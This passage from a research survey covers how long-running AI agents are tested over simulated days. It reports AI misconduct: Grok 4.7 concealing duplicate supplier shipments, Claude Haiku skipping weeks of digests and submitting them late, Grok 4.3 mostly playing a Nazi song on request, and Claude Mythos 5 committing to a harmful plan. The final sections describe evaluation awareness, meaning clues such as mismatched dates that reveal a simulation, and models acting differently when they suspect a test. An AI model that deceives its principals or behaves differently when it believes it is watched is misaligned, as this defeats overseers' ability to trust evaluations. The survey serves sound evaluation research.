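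Grok 4.7 shows accumulation more clearly. When suppliers sent it duplicate shipments by mistake, it hid them, and Andon Labs found this recorded as a policy in its notes. The agent could then follow the policy on later days without reconsidering it. A test of one of those later days that started with empty notes would not include the policy.

*AutoVend* (2026) lists several other business simulations that appeared in 2026: Merchant-Bench, StoreBench, Business Arena, E-Commerce Bench and RetailBench. It argues that a final balance alone reveals little about why an agent did well or badly. Some of these benchmarks therefore also trace gains and losses to particular actions.

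### Decisions whose results arrive later

In a business, the delay between a decision and its result may cause the trouble. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), an agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent can set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large clients. Revenue arrives on billing cycles, and research takes days or weeks to produce results.

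The simulator calculates each customer group's expected new prospects by multiplying several factors, including the effect of advertising and the company's reputation with that group. When an agent cuts spending on customer support, the only visible effect that day is a lower bill. If the cut lowers the company's reputation with a group by a fifth, the same advertising brings in a fifth fewer prospects from that group for as long as the damage lasts.

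Chen and colleagues ran each model three times. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ended their best run with more than the $1 million they started with, and none did as well as a fixed set of rules that uses no language model. Opus 4.8 at first attracted more customers than Fable 5 but lost them all partway through, while Fable 5 kept a smaller customer base to the end. A tester who sampled a day from the early months would have wrongly preferred Opus 4.8.

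Starting a separate day from a realistic state doesn't solve this, because the evidence needed to grade that day only appears later. The tester could keep the simulation going after the tested day and let the fixed rules run the company for another 100 days, once with the agent's decision and once without it, then compare the company's cash in the two runs. CEO-Bench suits this method because different parts of its simulation use separate random number generators, so a change in one part needn't alter the random events in the others.

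### What memory added over 30 workdays

History also helps agents, and Jung and colleagues provide the largest set of results on how much it helps. They ran ten models through the MetaClaw scenario, which has 346 graded rounds over 30 workdays. Each model ran in Claude Code with five memory settings, in Hermes with four, and in Codex with its built-in memory. Half of the 100 runs took less than 5.9 real hours.

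Turning on the harness's built-in memory raised every model's pass rate in both harnesses, by an average of 12.6 percentage points in Claude Code and 14.4 in Hermes. Adding a separate memory system on top was less reliable, and in 11 of 50 combinations the agent scored lower than with built-in memory alone. For instance, adding Mem0 lowered Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's pass rate in Hermes from 71.4% to 63.3%.

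These figures are net effects. If a memory system turns 60 failed rounds into passes and 20 passed rounds into failures, the score rises by 40 rounds and doesn't show the 20 new failures. To find failures that memory causes, a tester has to identify the rounds that the agent passes without memory and fails with it, then rerun them to rule out chance.

Even the agents without memory could search transcripts of their earlier sessions. Most models rarely did, but Google's Gemini-3.7F used 7.6% of its tool calls for this, and it had the highest pass rate among the agents without memory in both harnesses. A tester who wants a clean start therefore has to delete the old transcripts as well as the notes.

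Another of their experiments produced a failure that can't happen on the first day. They split long conversation histories into sessions on consecutive simulated days, stopped the agent between sessions, and used the last session to ask a question about the earlier material. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Claude Code's built-in memory scored 91 and Hermes's only 51. Hermes's memory has a small size limit and rejects new facts once it is full, so it never stored most of them. Adding Hindsight, which has no such limit, raised Hermes's score to 74. A test that gave Hermes one fact on Monday and asked about it on Tuesday would have missed the problem, because the memory would not have filled up.

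### Schedules, habits and budgets

When agents had to manage their own time in ReLiveGym's replayed weeks, those using a sleep timer sometimes skipped whole days in two browser tasks. One of these tasks gave the agent two months to record 63 company filings, each by the next opening of the stock market. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 terra got 23.3% of them right and on time with a sleep timer, and 83.1% with scheduled jobs. The usual separate test day can't reveal this problem, because the tester begins it by waking the agent.

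Scheduled jobs did worse on a task in which agents kept a month of forecasts up to date. On a scale where 0 means always forecasting the average rate and 100 means perfect foresight, terra scored 16.6 with the sleep timer and −5.4 with scheduled jobs. Agents on a schedule woke most often, and each time they tended to push their forecasts closer to a certain yes or no. Any one revision might look reasonable, but after many of them the agent was often confident in a wrong forecast.

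Some runs performed poorly from the start and did not improve. In a task to predict which Reddit posts would become popular, a correct recommendation earns less credit as the post ages, and none after six hours. An agent that wakes every 12 hours therefore finds about half the posts too late. One run of Qwen-3.7-plus settled on that interval and scored 5.5, compared with 38 for runs that woke every six hours. Agents seldom reconsidered their interval, and its weekly median moved by less than an hour.

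This habit was detectable in less than a month. Jin and colleagues started three agents together, accepted output only from the one with the best record so far, and dropped the weaker ones on days 2 and 7. Under this method, Qwen's average with the sleep timer rose from 23.9 to 32.1. Giving agents a daily summary of their past results helped less consistently. A tester could probably catch the habit in a one-week run from a clean start, as long as the agent sets its own schedule.

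Other agents followed their instructions at first and then drifted from them. Claude Haiku, asked for a daily digest, delivered it for a week, slept for three weeks, and tried to hand in the missing digests on the last day. The harness deletes old messages when the context grows too long, but it always keeps the instruction, so the instruction was still in the agent's context when the agent broke it.

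Running out of budget is another failure that appears only over time. On the Reddit task with scheduled jobs, Claude Haiku 4.5 used up its budget for model calls after 23% of the month on average. Multiplying the first day's cost by 30 could underestimate the total, because the context can grow over the first days and make each call more expensive. Memory also adds to the cost. When Qwen-3.7-plus watched the news on a schedule, its money ran out after 64% of the period with daily summaries and 71% without them.

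### When separate days give the same answer

Let *s* stand for everything that the agent and its surroundings carry into a morning, and *f*(*s*) for the chance that the day then fails. Over a run of *T* days,

expected failed days = E[*f*(*s*₁)] + E[*f*(*s*₂)] + … + E[*f*(*s*ₜ)], with *t* = *T*,

where E is an average over the states that runs reach by that morning. A tester who starts every day clean measures only the first term and multiplies it by *T*. This gives the right answer if the agent's history makes no difference.

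The sum doesn't depend on running the days in order. Separate days can therefore replace a long run, provided each starts from a state that a long run would produce and such states appear as often as they would in long runs. Each starting state must also be complete. It must include the agent's notes and, for example, any supplier's reply that is still on its way when the day begins.

Even then, the sum gives only the average number of failed days. If one day in ten fails, every month might contain about three bad days, or one month in ten might be bad from start to finish. The difference matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to leave an agent alone for a month, and only whole runs can reveal it.

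### A permission with a missing end date

An agent can pass every test day that starts from a clean state and still fail over a long run. In an invented example, an agent handles a project's invoices. On Monday, the manager leaves for a trip and writes that the agent may approve invoices up to $500 until Wednesday evening, after which it must ask again. The agent stores the message correctly, but that night memory consolidation shortens the note to "May approve invoices up to $500."

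| Day | What happens | Notes in the clean-start test | Notes in the chained run | Clean start | Chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Permission arrives, then a $200 invoice | None | None | Pass | Pass |
| Tuesday | $300 invoice | Permission until Wednesday evening | Permission, no end date | Pass | Pass |
| Wednesday | $700 invoice | Permission until Wednesday evening | Permission, no end date | Pass | Pass |
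| Thursday | $450 invoice | Permission has ended | Permission, no end date | Pass | **Fail** |
| Friday | Manager asks for a list of approvals | Thursday's invoice awaits approval | Agent approved Thursday's invoice | Pass | Pass |

On Thursday the clean-start agent asks the manager, because the tester gave it accurate notes. The chained agent pays the invoice because it correctly reads and follows its own notes, which went wrong in Monday night's consolidation. A tester who saw only Thursday's transcript might blame the agent's judgment instead. The chained agent passes on Friday because it truthfully reports what it did.

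If the tester saves the chained agent's state on Thursday morning, one day is enough to reproduce the failure. It is also possible to estimate how common the failure is without repeating the whole week, because

chance of failure = chance of reaching the bad state × chance that the bad state leads to a failure.

Suppose the tester runs Monday and the night after it 40 times, and the end date disappears in 12 of those runs. The tester then runs Thursday 20 times from one of the faulty states, and the agent pays without asking in 18. The estimate is that the failure occurs in 27% of weeks (0.3 × 0.9). This assumes that the faulty notes are all about equally misleading and that nothing on Tuesday or Wednesday would have corrected them. Testing the days separately saves little when a failure takes three days to emerge, but much more when it takes three months.

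### Chained days, snapshots and aged memory

The most direct way to get realistic starting states is to run the days in order and carry everything over from one to the next. MetaClaw does this, but Kai's simulator starts every day from a clean state.

Chaining days together makes testing more expensive. A simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 costs $810 in model fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. To test a change to how the agent behaves in November, the tester would also have to pay for January to October.

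The tester can avoid this with a snapshot, a saved copy of a chained run's complete state from which new runs can start. SCLATE's adapters list the agent's own state and the memory system's state separately, and specify how to write out unsaved data and how to copy and restore the state. The tester also needs to save the simulated clock, the event queue, the agent's scheduled jobs, the remaining budget, and whatever the simulated colleagues remember. If the restored queue lacks a reply that a colleague was about to send, the agent may wait for it all day.

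Jin and colleagues used saved states to test repairs during a run. They divided a four-week news task into nine three-day stretches. After each stretch, a coding agent revised the running agent's harness, and later stretches inherited the revision whether or not it helped. Three copies then continued from the same saved state of the world. The average score rose from 11.2 to 13.3 when a strong model made the revisions, but fell to 7.3 when a weaker one did.

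A tester can also take the snapshot from a real deployment. Petersson's 2026 talk *Vending-Bench* describes copying the history of an agent-run radio station and continuing it in simulation. The station's agent, a Gemini model, had once played a Nazi marching song live at a listener's request. That single incident couldn't show whether the choice was typical or a fluke. Andon Labs replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused every time.

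If a tester uses a snapshot saved from version A of an agent to test version B, the test shows how B handles A's notes. The tester needs to know this before an upgrade, because B will inherit those notes. The test doesn't show what notes B would have written over the same months, so B also needs some chained runs of its own.

The second problem is that late snapshots come only from runs that lasted. A run that ends in bankruptcy on day 90 produces no snapshot for day 300, so a set of day-300 snapshots will make the agent look more reliable than it is. The tester should report how many runs reached each day.

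When no long run exists yet, the tester can invent a starting state that looks as if it had built up over time. Ge, Peng and colleagues (2026) do this for whole computers in *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation*. A language model expands a short description of a person, such as a financial adviser, into a profile with current projects, colleagues and filing habits. It then plans the person's files, with dates and links between them. In the plan, the adviser downloads a report on 10 January 2025, builds a spreadsheet from it on 15 January, and uses the spreadsheet for a later analysis. The software creates the files in that order, so that each can draw on the earlier ones. Ge and colleagues made 1,000 such computers and had agents do about a month of simulated work on each. They did this to produce training data, but the method could also supply starting states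 for tests.

An invented history tends to be tidier than a real one. The adviser's spreadsheet follows from the report because the plan requires it to, whereas an agent's own memory may also contain wrong guesses, duplicated notes and half-finished jobs. Testers can plant such faults deliberately, and then choose a day that will bring them out:

| Failure to look for | State to plant | What the day should contain |
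|---|---|---|
| Stale memory | A permission without its end date | A request that the old permission would cover |
| Contradictory memory | Two notes with different dates for one meeting | A question about when to travel |
| Full memory | Notes just below the size limit | A new fact, a restart, then a question about the fact |
| Poor sleeping habit | A 12-hour sleep timer already running | An urgent message one hour into the sleep |
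| Spent budget | Enough money for half a normal day | A routine morning and an emergency at 16:00 |
| Business error | A company with few customers and a falling reputation | A spending decision, then 100 days under fixed rules |

Planting faults in an agent's memory takes little work and shows what the agent does if its memory goes wrong in a certain way. It doesn't show how often that happens, and it leaves out faults that nobody has thought of. A tester who has at least a few chained runs can check the invented memories by running the same day twice, once with invented memories and once with real ones from those runs. If the agent fails on 5% of days with invented memories and 20% with real ones, the invented memories are missing something important.

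### Thirty chained days are one run

A chained run of 30 days produces 30 daily results, and it is tempting to treat them as 30 observations. But an agent that picks a bad schedule on day 1 may fail on all of them for the same reason. Statisticians adjust for this with the formula

effective number of observations = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of results in a run and *ρ* measures how much more alike two results from the same run are than two from different runs. If *ρ* is 0, thirty days count as thirty. If it is 0.3, they count as about three, and if it is 1, they count as one.

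In an extreme case from ReLiveGym, the agent reports three market prices every hour for two weeks, which makes 1,008 graded reports per run. GPT-5.6 luna with a sleep timer averaged 68.2%, with a standard deviation between runs of 42.9 percentage points. If the reports had been independent, the standard deviation would have been about 1.5 points. From these figures, the formula gives an effective number of roughly 1.2 independent reports per run. The estimate is rough because it rests on only a few runs, but runs evidently tended to go well or badly as a whole, so grading more reports from each would have added almost no information.

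Jin and colleagues distinguish two causes of the large variation between repeated runs. Some of it comes from individual decisions, such as whether to send a particular alert, and testers can average this out by including more events. The rest comes from behavior that lasts through a run, such as sleeping too long or exhausting the budget, and only more runs reduce it. They treat this second part as a property of the agents rather than measurement noise, which seems right because a customer would get only one of those runs.

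The MetaClaw comparison has only one run of each of its 100 combinations, so small differences between them could easily be due to chance. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code passed 74.0% of rounds with GBrain and 71.1% with Hindsight, and a second run of each might reverse the order. The benefit of built-in memory is much more certain because it appeared in all 20 comparisons, ten models in each of two harnesses. If memory made no difference, the chance of all 20 favoring it would be about one in a million.

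Jung and colleagues grouped the rounds by simulated day when they tested whether training had improved the small Qwen model, which accounts for the similarity between rounds within a day. This is better than treating every round as independent, but it still treats the days as independent. In a chained run with memory they aren't, so the true uncertainty may be larger than reported.

Adding agents to a shared world doesn't add independent observations, because the agents influence one another. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* is a platform for studying, among other things, whether small differences on day 1 grow into very different outcomes by day 30. Its first study ran five worlds with ten agents each and a different model in every world, so the fifty agents provide only one independent observation per model.

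Many runs from one snapshot have a similar limit. The 25 replays at the radio station give good evidence about that request at that moment in the station's history, but little about other stations. Even for that moment, 25 refusals out of 25 leave some doubt, because a model that played the song 11% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all 25 times.

To test for failures that build up, the tester therefore has to count independent chains. If a fault develops in one month-long chain out of ten, five chains will miss it 59% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 29. At MetaClaw's median of 5.9 hours a run, 29 chains need about 171 hours of running time, or an afternoon if they all run at once. For a year-long simulation at Astra's price, 29 chains would cost about $23,500. A tester with less money could run a handful of full chains, save snapshots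 from each at several ages, and spend the rest on separate days that start from as many different chains as possible.

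## Does speeding up time change how the agent performs?

A tester who runs 40 simulated days in an afternoon assumes that the agent would behave much the same way over 40 real days. But some failures happen only because real hours pass, and skipping the nights might change how the agent behaves. Jung and colleagues tested the assumption directly, though only on scenarios that last a few minutes.

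### The same scenarios with and without jumps

They took 25 of *Gaia2*'s Time scenarios and 25 of its Adaptability scenarios, in which the agent must change its plans after something happens. The agent was always Hermes with Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, and the same judge graded every run. The agent did the scenarios on three systems:

- *Gaia2*'s own software, which follows real time except when the agent calls a waiting tool
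- SCLATE with a clock that only flows at real speed
- SCLATE with its usual clock, which also jumps when nothing is happening

Each scenario ran seven times on each system, for a total of 1,050 runs. The two versions of SCLATE differ only in whether the clock jumps, so comparing them isolates the effect of skipping time. Comparing SCLATE with *Gaia2*'s software shows whether moving the scenarios to a different system changed the results.

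All three systems delivered every scheduled event, in the same order. The median event arrived within 0.9 seconds of its scheduled time, and none was more than 2.0 seconds off. *Gaia2* accepts an action up to 25 seconds late, so timing errors this small would rarely affect whether the agent passes.

The pass rates on the three systems overlapped, which is evidence against a large effect but doesn't rule out a small one. On the full benchmark, the same agent passed 13.8% of Time scenarios and 15.0% of Adaptability scenarios. If its pass rate was similar here, the difference between two systems has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, given 175 runs in each category on each system, though using the same scenarios on each system narrows this somewhat. Skipping time could have made the agent pass a third fewer runs without producing a clear difference in the results.

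Equal pass rates could also hide changes that cancel out, if jumping made some scenarios easier and others harder. Jung and colleagues therefore compared individual runs. An SCLATE run and a *Gaia2* run of the same scenario disagreed about as often as two runs on the same system. To see how much this tells us, let *p* be the agent's chance of passing a scenario on one system and *q* its chance on the other. Two runs on the first system disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and a little algebra gives

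disagreement between systems − average disagreement within a system = (*p* − *q*)².

Because the differences in pass rate are squared, opposite changes can't cancel. If one scenario went from always failing to always passing and another did the reverse, the overall pass rate would stay the same, but runs of those scenarios on different systems would disagree every time. Squaring also makes small changes very hard to see, since a drop of 10 percentage points on every scenario would add only one percentage point of disagreement. The experiment is therefore better at ruling out large effects on particular scenarios than a modest effect on all of them.

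Jung and colleagues had to change how *Gaia2* ends a run to get a usable comparison. The original software judges the agent at its first message to the user and stops there. In a Time scenario, that message may be only a progress report, and under this rule every Time run on the original system failed, even if the agent later acted on time. The researchers instead let each run continue until the agent had answered the last event, then graded the whole run. This seems fair, since the clocks can't be compared if every run on one system fails.

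The experiment's main limitation is that the clock skipped little time. It jumped in only about half of the Time runs, and it compressed time by a factor of 4.3 at most. Each scenario took place in a single session, so the agent never restarted, consolidated its memory overnight or opened a new session the next morning. The experiment tested only one model in one harness, and a model that passes more often would have more passes that speeding up time could turn into failures.

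### Forty days in six hours

The month-long runs compressed time much more. In Jung and colleagues' 100 runs of the MetaClaw scenario, the median run covered 40 calendar days in 5.9 real hours, 162 times faster than real time. The ratio for all the runs combined was 142, because slower runs account for more of the total real time.

Almost all of the speedup came from skipping time when the agent wasn't working. In the 11-hour run with the GBrain memory system, 70 jumps skipped 39.5 simulated days, including every night and weekend, in 22 real seconds in total. The remaining half day passed at real speed while the agent worked, so it had as long for each task as it would have in an office.

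Nobody ran these 40 days in real time. Jung and colleagues call running such scenarios in real time "prohibitively slow", and Xia and colleagues, who created the scenario, also only simulated its days. There is therefore no direct evidence that an agent scoring 74% in six hours would score the same over 40 real days. Xia and colleagues also wrote the tasks themselves instead of collecting them from users, and they warn that the size of the improvements they measured may not carry over to real work. A real-time run would test whether speeding up time changes the score, but it wouldn't show whether the tasks are realistic.

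Such a run would be slow but not especially expensive, because the agent would make roughly the same model calls as in the compressed run and sit idle for the rest of the 40 days. A lab could run ten copies for six weeks and compare them with ten compressed runs.

### Ten minutes against forty

SentinelBench provides the best evidence that duration matters. Maldaner and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same 100 monitoring tasks twice in real time, once at the usual length of up to ten minutes and once stretched to up to 40 minutes. The short version is like the long one run at four times the speed.

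The agent had either the ordinary timer, `sleep`, or the page-watching tool, `wait_for`. With `wait_for`, the agent describes the event it is waiting for. The tool then compares the page's text with an earlier copy once a second and calls the model only when something new appears.

| | `sleep`, 10 min | `sleep`, 40 min | `wait_for`, 10 min | `wait_for`, 40 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 68% | 56% | 75% | 69% |
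| Median cost per task | $1.17 | $4.65 | $0.23 | $0.48 |
| Median reaction time | 42.3 s | 38.9 s | 51.7 s | 54.8 s |

When the tasks became four times as long, the median cost quadrupled with `sleep` and roughly doubled with `wait_for`. Agents using `sleep` usually paused for five to ten seconds or not at all, and each check added the cost of a model call. Even in the ten-minute tasks, GPT-5.4 made a median of 19.5 tool calls with `sleep` and six with `wait_for`. The most expensive 40-minute task cost $31.15 with `sleep` and $10.59 with `wait_for`.

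A short test hides much of this because the bill has two parts:

cost of a task = fixed cost + cost per minute × minutes of waiting.

The fixed part covers steps such as reading the instructions, finding the right page and carrying out the final action. A straight line through each pair of medians puts the cost per minute at about 11.6 cents with `sleep` and 0.8 cents with `wait_for`, a ratio of 14. The total costs in the ten-minute test differ only by a factor of five, because the fixed part makes up most of the `wait_for` cost. If the lines continued, an eight-hour watch would cost about $56 with `sleep` and $4 with `wait_for`, though this is a rough projection from two points. A developer who had seen only the ten-minute costs might have judged `sleep` affordable.

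Longer waits also give the agent more chances to quit. Most of the 40-minute failures with `sleep` happened because the agent gave up before the event. But the effect on completion is less certain than the effect on cost. With 100 tasks per setting, the fall from 75% to 69% could easily be due to chance, and the fall from 68% to 56% is only suggestive.

A clock that jumps can still show the overhead of polling. If it stops whenever one of the agent's sleeps ends, an agent that checks every 30 seconds still makes 80 checks in 40 simulated minutes, with the overhead of each. That overhead disappears if the tester moves the events closer together, as in the ten-minute version, or lets the clock skip the agent's wake-ups.

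### What engineers learned from washing machines

Manufacturers have faced the same problem for decades. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a satellite builder who may have eight months to test parts that must work for 10 or 15 years. In accelerated life testing, engineers apply heat, voltage or heavier use to make a product fail sooner, then work out how long it would last in normal conditions.

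Heavier use is the form of accelerated testing closest to what testers do with agents. Escobar and Meeker describe a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. If engineers run 112 loads a week, in effect skipping the time when the machine would have stood empty, the median falls to about ten months. The calculation assumes that the number of loads a bearing survives doesn't depend on how quickly the loads follow one another.

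NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute, gives the general condition. Acceleration is genuine if the test produces the same failures as normal use, only sooner. In the simplest case,

time to failure in use = acceleration factor × time to failure in the test.

The factor for the bearing is 14. But NIST warns that each cause of failure generally has its own factor, so engineers should analyze the causes separately. Suppose the machine also has a seal that deteriorates even when the machine isn't used. Running 14 times as many loads doesn't age the seal 14 times as fast, so after ten months the engineers know a lot about the bearing but have only ten months' evidence about the seal. If the drum rusts only when it sits damp between loads, the heavily used machine may never rust.

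Failures in an always-on agent have the same mixture of causes. In a MetaClaw run that takes 5.9 hours, the factor is about 162 for failures that depend on how much work the agent has done, such as a memory filling up, and for failures tied to the date, provided the program reads the simulated clock. The factor is 1 for failures that depend on real hours. A clean run is therefore evidence that the agent can go 40 days without filling its memory, but only six hours without a failure that depends on real waiting.

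Acceleration can also cause failures that would never occur in normal use. Escobar and Meeker mention a case in which engineers spent heavily to remove a fault that appeared only under the extreme stress of the test. Similarly, a browser may reject a website's certificate because the simulated date is wrong. Before changing the agent, the tester should find the cause of the failure and check whether it could occur at normal speed.

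An agent can also use idle time. Xia and colleagues built one that retrains its model during set sleeping hours, after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or during meetings on the user's calendar. If the simulated night lasts one real second, the training can't run. The simulator would have to count the training as work and run the clock at real speed until the training finished, which would lose much of the speedup.

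### A bug that needed an idle hour

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a failure caused by idle time. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made its previous choices. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the harness kept clearing it on every later turn in that session. Users found Claude forgetful and repetitive, and it made odd tool choices.

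The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only stale sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One experiment hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested versions meant for the public. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

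A simulated clock might have caught this bug. The harness decided when to clear the reasoning, so a two-hour jump could have triggered the bug if Claude Code measured the idle hour on a clock the tester controlled. The scenario would also have needed to return to the same session and continue for several turns. The traced MetaClaw run is poorly suited to this because its tasks follow one another without long gaps, and after the night's jump, the old session handles only a request to save the day's facts before a new session opens.

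The reason for the original change is harder to simulate. Model providers cache recently processed text, which makes the next call cheaper and faster, and discard it after a period of inactivity. InfoQ (2026) reports an extreme case described by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team. If a user returned to a 900,000-token conversation after an hour, none of it would be in the cache, and processing it again would use up a significant part of the user's allowance.

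The provider's cache expires in real time. If a tester skips a two-hour lunch break in one second, the conversation may still be in the cache, so the next call may cost less and finish faster than it would in real use. The tester can correct the cost by using the uncached price for that call. Measuring the agent's speed accurately requires waiting in real time or bypassing the cache.

### Putting the failures back

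Skipping time removes some failures. Testers can add many of them back to the event stream, but only if they know which ones to add.

| Cause of failure | What the tester can inject | What a compressed run still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring credentials | Cancel a login at a set simulated time | Expiry on outside servers, and time limits nobody knew about |
| Outages | Make the model or an app return errors for two simulated hours | Unplanned outages and unfamiliar kinds of error |
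| Changing interfaces | Move a button or rename a database column on day 12 | Changes that nobody has designed yet |
| Model and harness updates | Switch versions partway through, keeping the agent's memory | Future versions and unannounced changes |
| Memory leaks | Limit the available memory or kill the process | Leaks that grow with real hours |
| Slow human replies | Schedule the answer for three days later | What the person forgets or does elsewhere in the meantime |

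**Outages** that occur naturally are unlikely to happen during a compressed test. If a provider had a serious outage once a month on average, the chance of at least one would be 74% over 40 real days but 0.8% over 5.9 hours. A real agent would sleep through some outages but would still encounter more than the simulated agent does. Testers could conveniently simulate an outage by injecting errors at SCLATE's proxy for model calls, and the simulated clock should determine when it ends. In a two-hour outage, an agent that retries once a minute would then make about 120 attempts, while one that goes to sleep for three hours would miss the outage entirely.

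**Updates** are frequent enough to matter within a single scenario. The MetaClaw scenario runs from 16 March to 24 April 2026 in simulated time. Anthropic says that between those dates in real time, it introduced the reasoning bug into Claude Code, restored a higher default level of reasoning, fixed the bug, added an instruction to write more briefly, and removed that instruction after it hurt coding quality. A user of Opus 4.6 on the default settings would have experienced all five changes. A six-hour run will usually include none of them. Testers can replay old updates if they kept the old versions, and can switch to a new version before releasing it, but they can't include a model that isn't available yet.

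A compressed test may or may not expose **memory leaks**, in which a program holds on to computer memory it no longer needs. If the harness leaks a megabyte with every message, the compressed run exposes the leak after the same number of messages as a real one. But suppose a watcher program leaks 10 megabytes an hour, even when nothing is happening, and crashes at 2,000 megabytes. In real use, it would crash on the ninth day. In a 5.9-hour test, it would leak only 59 megabytes and seem fine. Limiting its memory to 50 megabytes would show how the agent copes with the crash, but not that the leak exists. To find the leak, the tester has to leave the program running in real time, which costs little because the model doesn't have to run.

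Slow replies are easy to simulate because the clock can jump ahead three days as easily as three minutes. The agent's memory can go through its nightly consolidations in between, so a tester can check whether the agent still understands the question it asked. Over three real days, however, the agent's login may also expire, the provider will probably empty its cache, and the harness may restart under a new version. Jumping the clock doesn't age anything that depends on real hours, so to make the wait realistic, the tester has to schedule the expired login, the restart and the update along with the reply.

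## Can the agent tell that its days are simulated?

Making a simulated wait more realistic may also stop the agent from noticing the simulation. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. If an agent behaves differently once it recognizes a test, the tester learns less about how it will behave in use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

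### Clues from simulated time

An agent doesn't run during a skipped night, so if all its clocks agree, it can't observe the jump. But it may notice that overnight work is missing. For example, a program that checks a page once a minute and logs each check would write 480 lines in eight hours. If the simulator skips those checks, the log will have no entries for that night.

Conflicting dates are easier to spot, and some come from outside the tester's system. OpenAI's API, which developers' programs use to reach the model, gave GPT-5 the real date. Andon Labs reports in *You can't eval GPT5 anymore* that GPT-5-mini noticed during its simulations that the user's date was 10 August 2026 while the system date was 17 September 2025. Once the model knew it was in a simulation, it began to question other details, such as how readily suppliers accepted payment and delivered. Starting the scenario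 on the real date would prevent the conflict only until the simulation skipped its first night.

A correct date can also mislead a model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an exercise in which a misconfiguration gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the real internet. The model took the year 2026 on real systems as proof that they were staged.

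Other clues come from the people and companies in the scenario. An agent with web search may find that a supplier who writes every day has no website. If the clock stands still while a simulated colleague writes, the colleague's reply has the same timestamp as the question. The volume of events may also be a clue, since *Gaia2*'s noisy setting would produce about 600 irrelevant events an hour. An always-on agent can also compare days, and may find it suspicious that forty in a row each contain exactly one dilemma. If the agent writes "the customers are simulated" in its notes on day 3, it may start every later day with that belief.

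The evidence for these clues comes from single transcripts and plausible reasoning, not counts of how often each one reveals a simulation. Fixing the dates may also matter less than it seems. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a study of open-weight models in scenarios that tempt agents to misbehave, found that awareness of being evaluated depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was.

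### What models write unprompted

The simplest measure is how often a model mentions a test unprompted in its reasoning or output. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes a rise from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of a model from one training run. Anthropic reports a significantly higher rate for the newer Sonnet 5 than for earlier models.

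The rate depends heavily on the task. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports a rate below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. A tester can't assume that a rate from another benchmark holds for a simulated office.

A model can also act on a belief it never writes down. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a program expects) more often in code that looked like a test. They then resampled one model's reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of testing. The model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in the test-like cases.

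Anthropic therefore also examines the model's internal state. An investigator with tools for reading that state reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this belief shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

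These rates are high, but the audits look for misconduct and may resemble tests more than an ordinary workday does. As cheema objects, the system card gives little or no estimate of how the belief changed the model's behavior. An agent that checked an invoice twice because it suspected a test could get the same high score as one that hid a payment for the same reason.

### What models answer when asked

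A model that doesn't mention a test may still recognize one when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about whether each transcript came from a test. The researchers scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

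Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For each of the three companies, the newest model scored highest, so models released since may score even higher. But the transcripts were mostly short exchanges and coding sessions, which are very different from an agent's fortieth day in a simulated job.

Models also mistake real work for a test. In one part of the study, six models judged real conversations, and about half of their answers called the conversations evaluations. Models can make this mistake and still have a high AUROC, which measures only how reliably they rate tests as more test-like than real conversations. If an agent says its simulated office is fake, the tester should check how often it says the same about a real one.

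The answer can depend on how and when the tester asks. In a later assessment of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic paused copies of the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to a harmful plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The share later fell almost to zero, then jumped to about 40% after the harness condensed the model's context for the second time. Describing the question as a private note raised acknowledgment from 13% to 27%. In a long simulated run, a tester should therefore ask on several days, and ask a copy of the agent, since the question itself could make the agent suspicious.

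### What happens when the belief changes

To learn whether an agent's belief that its days are simulated affects its behavior, a tester has to change the belief and see whether the behavior changes. The agent's remarks and answers don't show this.

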